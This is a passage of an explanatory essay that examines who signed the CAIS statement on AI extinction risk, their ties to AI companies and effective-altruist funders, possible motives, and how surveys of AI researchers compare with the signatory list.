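CAIS labelled 43% of the signatories as AI scientists. The other academics included physicists, philosophers, lawyers, a professor of art and a professor of music and technology. Google (including DeepMind) had 38 people on the list, OpenAI 15 and Anthropic 10, counting the four who also held university posts. Together, the three firms accounted for about one signatory in six.

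The list omits some signatories' ties to AI companies. Scott Aaronson appears as a professor in Texas, though he was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, and Hinton appears as an emeritus professor, though he had worked for Google until the month the statement was published.

### Ties to effective altruism

Nine signatories had close ties to effective altruism. Moskovitz and Tallinn were donors, and CAIS listed them under their companies, Asana and Skype. Holden Karnofsky, Ajeya Cotra and Andrew Snyder-Beattie worked at Open Philanthropy, and Natalie Cargill and Carl Robichaud worked at Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors on EA causes. MacAskill and Ord, the movement's founders, signed under their Oxford posts. Robichaud made grants on nuclear weapons and Snyder-Beattie made grants on pandemics, so each knew about a danger that the statement compared with AI.

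About 15 more people worked for organisations concerned mainly with AI safety or humanity's long-term future, such as CAIS itself, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute. Many such groups depended on EA money. Adding these people brings the total to about 24, or 6% of the list.

Research grants are harder to count because they don't appear in job titles. Krueger and Hendrycks had received research money from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had also helped Stuart Russell launch his Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, and had supported safety research at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, from 2017. It was funding a CAIS philosophy fellowship in spring 2023, so any fellow who signed would belong in this group too.

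The number of people with EA ties is therefore above 24, but it is very unlikely to approach half the list. The total would be only about 150 of the 376 even if it included all 100 academics labelled "AI Scientists" and everyone from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had taken a grant from Open Philanthropy, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

However, most of the statement's authority came from a few famous signatories, and ties to EA funders are more common among them. None of the first 20 people listed was a major EA donor or worked for an EA organisation, but at least five helped to lead organisations that had taken money from Open Philanthropy or its main donor: Bengio, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, and Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic.

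Many other signatories have no evident tie to effective-altruist funders. They include the climate writer Bill McKibben, the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, and Martin Hellman, who helped invent modern cryptography. Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University signed, as did Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and a later copy of the Center for AI Safety's list adds researchers at the Chinese companies SenseTime and ByteDance. Professors in Manila, Johannesburg and Concepción, Chile, also signed. It seems unlikely that a small group of American donors could have bought the support of people in so many fields and countries. But McKibben and Tribe are not AI researchers, so their signatures are little evidence of what AI researchers think.

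### Hinton and Bengio

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, recalls that Hinton, on leaving Google, said he had believed general AI was decades away but had come to expect it sooner. He put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. More than three years later, he told the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction seemed a reasonable estimate, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. At 75 he could afford to leave Google, so his resignation doesn't prove that he sacrificed much, but he did give up a position at a leading AI company to say this, and EA money isn't needed to explain why.

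Bengio's case is less clear-cut because Open Philanthropy did support his institute. But the timing suggests that the grant didn't change his mind. It came in 2017, and he began warning the public about extinction in 2023, after ChatGPT had led him to expect human-level AI much sooner. By then he had a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and a large institute with public funding. The grant may still have mattered by bringing him and his students into contact with people who had worried about extinction for years.

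### How money can build a community

Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton have developed that last possibility into a better argument than the one about individual grants. In the spring of 2022, a year before the statement, they began finding out which research, fellowships, institutions and community projects in AI safety were receiving money, and then looked at what the money had produced. In *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture*, an essay on the academic blog Crooked Timber, Ahmed (2023) describes the result as an "epistemic culture", a sociologist's term for the habits by which a community decides what counts as knowledge and passes it on.

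The longer paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examines four ways this happens. Web forums and career advisers draw people in and direct them to jobs, including at OpenAI. Forecasters predict when AI will pass certain milestones, and quick progress then becomes a reason to spend more on safety. The community produces its own research. It also runs competitions with prize pools of up to $1 million, increasingly at mainstream computer science conferences. Open Philanthropy's February 2023 grant to CAIS, for example, paid for competition prizes at NeurIPS.

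Ahmed accepts that a growing number of people in AI safety have no affiliation with EA, but argues that they still pass through institutions that EA ideas have shaped. If she is right, counting grants misses most of the influence, since a student could read a funded forum, attend a funded workshop and join a company's safety team without receiving a grant. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* similarly describes how wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade and created a "pipeline of talent" into AI labs, universities, think tanks and government.

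This probably explains a good part of the list, especially the younger safety researchers at the companies. It explains much less about why an emeritus professor of robotics in Tokyo or the 156 academics from other fields signed. Ahmed also describes the fear as being about a future "hundreds of years from now", but Hinton grew worried because he thought advanced AI was closer than that. And the Princeton group mapped how ideas spread without measuring how many people would have reached the same view anyway. Funding can create a concern or help people who already have it find each other, and either would produce much the same forums and fellowships.

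### Did the companies sign for their own benefit?

Other critics shared Emily Bender's suspicion that the companies were promoting themselves. On the day of publication, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", as Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thought the executives were bluffing, like a man in a bar who shouts for his friends to hold him back.

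Regulation is a more concrete possible motive for signing. Schneier and Sanders argued in *AI Risks* (2023) that the rules Altman wanted would be expensive to follow and would probably protect the leading companies from start-ups. Altman could have had this motive whether or not he was sincere about extinction, and the list of signatories can't show whether he did. But Schneier and Sanders also named Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as an executive asking for regulation, and the Center for AI Safety pointed out in its press release that Meta's leaders had not signed. If signing was an easy way to win publicity or favourable rules, Meta's leaders didn't use it. Meta did have a commercial reason not to sign, because it was releasing its models for anyone to download and had more to lose from strict limits.

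Commercial self-interest cannot explain most of the academics' signatures, since they had no AI model to sell. Two-thirds of the signatories were academics who listed no company affiliation, and a retired computer scientist gains nothing when regulation burdens OpenAI's competitors. A professor might hope for attention or research money, and the six academics who also held company posts had more at stake, as did people like Aaronson.

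### Why signatures cannot measure consensus

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He was then Meta's chief AI scientist and considered the chance of an AI catastrophe close to zero. Felix Juefei Xu, a research scientist at Meta AI, does appear in the later copy of the list. The list does not include Andrew Ng, whose online courses taught machine learning to a huge audience, or anyone from Apple or Amazon.

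LeCun's and Ng's absence is easy to notice because they are famous. Nobody recorded how many other researchers saw the statement and declined to sign, or how many never heard of it. CAIS also left out names it thought were not prominent enough. The list therefore can't show what share of AI researchers supported the statement. Later in 2023, the research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers who had published at leading AI venues to take a survey. Even if it had invited all 161 signatories whom CAIS called AI scientists, they would have made up less than 1% of that group.

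People who volunteer also differ from people who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event began, the organisers asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, in nearly the same words that AI Impacts had used with researchers. The audience's average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers. Two years of AI progress and small changes to the question may explain some of the gap, but the organisers also attributed it to who chose to come.

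The order of signing also matters, because Hinton and a few other prominent experts saw the text first. Their names may have freed others to admit to worries they already had. Lichtenberg describes another possible effect, which economists call an information cascade, where people stop relying on their own judgement and copy others once enough respected people have endorsed something. A cascade can make agreement look wider than it is. Both effects may have occurred with the statement, and the list of names would look the same in either case.

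Schneier signed the statement without believing that AI threatened extinction, so a signature may reveal little about what a signatory believed. He ended his explanation with "I should also learn not to sign on to group statements." In the same post, he agreed with three critics of the statement, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, that most signatories probably thought runaway AI would need a further scientific breakthrough. The critics argued that, if so, more urgent harms such as inequality deserved more weight. By October, he and Sanders were writing about "doomsayers" and naming Hinton and Bengio among them. Schneier may have been unusual, but few signatories have publicly explained what they meant, so it is impossible to count how many others read the statement as he did.

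### What surveys of AI researchers found

Surveys ask people who did not volunteer a view, which makes them a better guide to the field. The largest recent one came from University College London in 2025. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI*, reports that her team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question: "What worries you most about AI?" She then sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Her account, which names no funder, gives these results among others:

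| Concern | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

This is strong evidence against any claim that extinction was the field's main worry. It also shows that a small minority can supply a long list of signatories, since 3.4% of those answers is about 126 people, not far short of the 161 AI scientists who signed. But the question was about people's greatest worry, so someone who answered "misuse" might still have thought extinction risk should be a global priority, which is all the statement said.

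*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports much more alarming estimates, but for a different question. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing what the others said. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A severe cyberattack might pass the financial threshold without killing anyone, so the result is weak evidence about extinction.

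The best-known figures on extinction itself date from October 2023, five months after the statement, when Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 1,321 who answered a question on the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" gave a median of 5%.

Critics of the statement have reasons to distrust this number. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has taken EA money, and its lead researcher, Katja Grace, had signed the statement. Only about 14% of those invited took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and refused to answer them because he thought they took the "existential-risk perspective" for granted. Grace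 and colleagues checked whether some groups were more likely to take part, and in AI Impacts' *FAQ* Grace defended the method against what she called misconceptions. Even allowing generously for bias, it would be surprising if most of those who gave 5% or more had come through EA institutions.

The London and AI Impacts results are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a one-in-twenty chance and still worry more about fraud or propaganda, which are happening already. The signatories' view was therefore not confined to a funded network, although only a minority ranked extinction as their top concern. Opinion may have moved since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, though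 people can want that for many reasons besides extinction.

### What company researchers said in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included John Schulman and Jared Kaplan, who had also signed the CAIS statement. *Pacing the Frontier* warned that AI might advance beyond people's ability to control it but did not mention extinction.

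In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks said that senior employees tended to be more worried than junior ones. Neel Nanda of DeepMind also gave a figure of at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the companies, replied that he knew of no realistic way for AI to kill all humans.

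These warnings revived the old suspicions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* noted that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or "fear marketing". Moskovitz and Tallinn, two of the biggest donors to AI safety, had invested in Anthropic early and stood to gain if it did well. But Coxon had little to gain from raising Anthropic's value, since he left two months before he would have received his shares. The warnings were also doubtful as marketing, since Sacks responded by demanding that the share sale stop pending an investigation of Coxon's claims.
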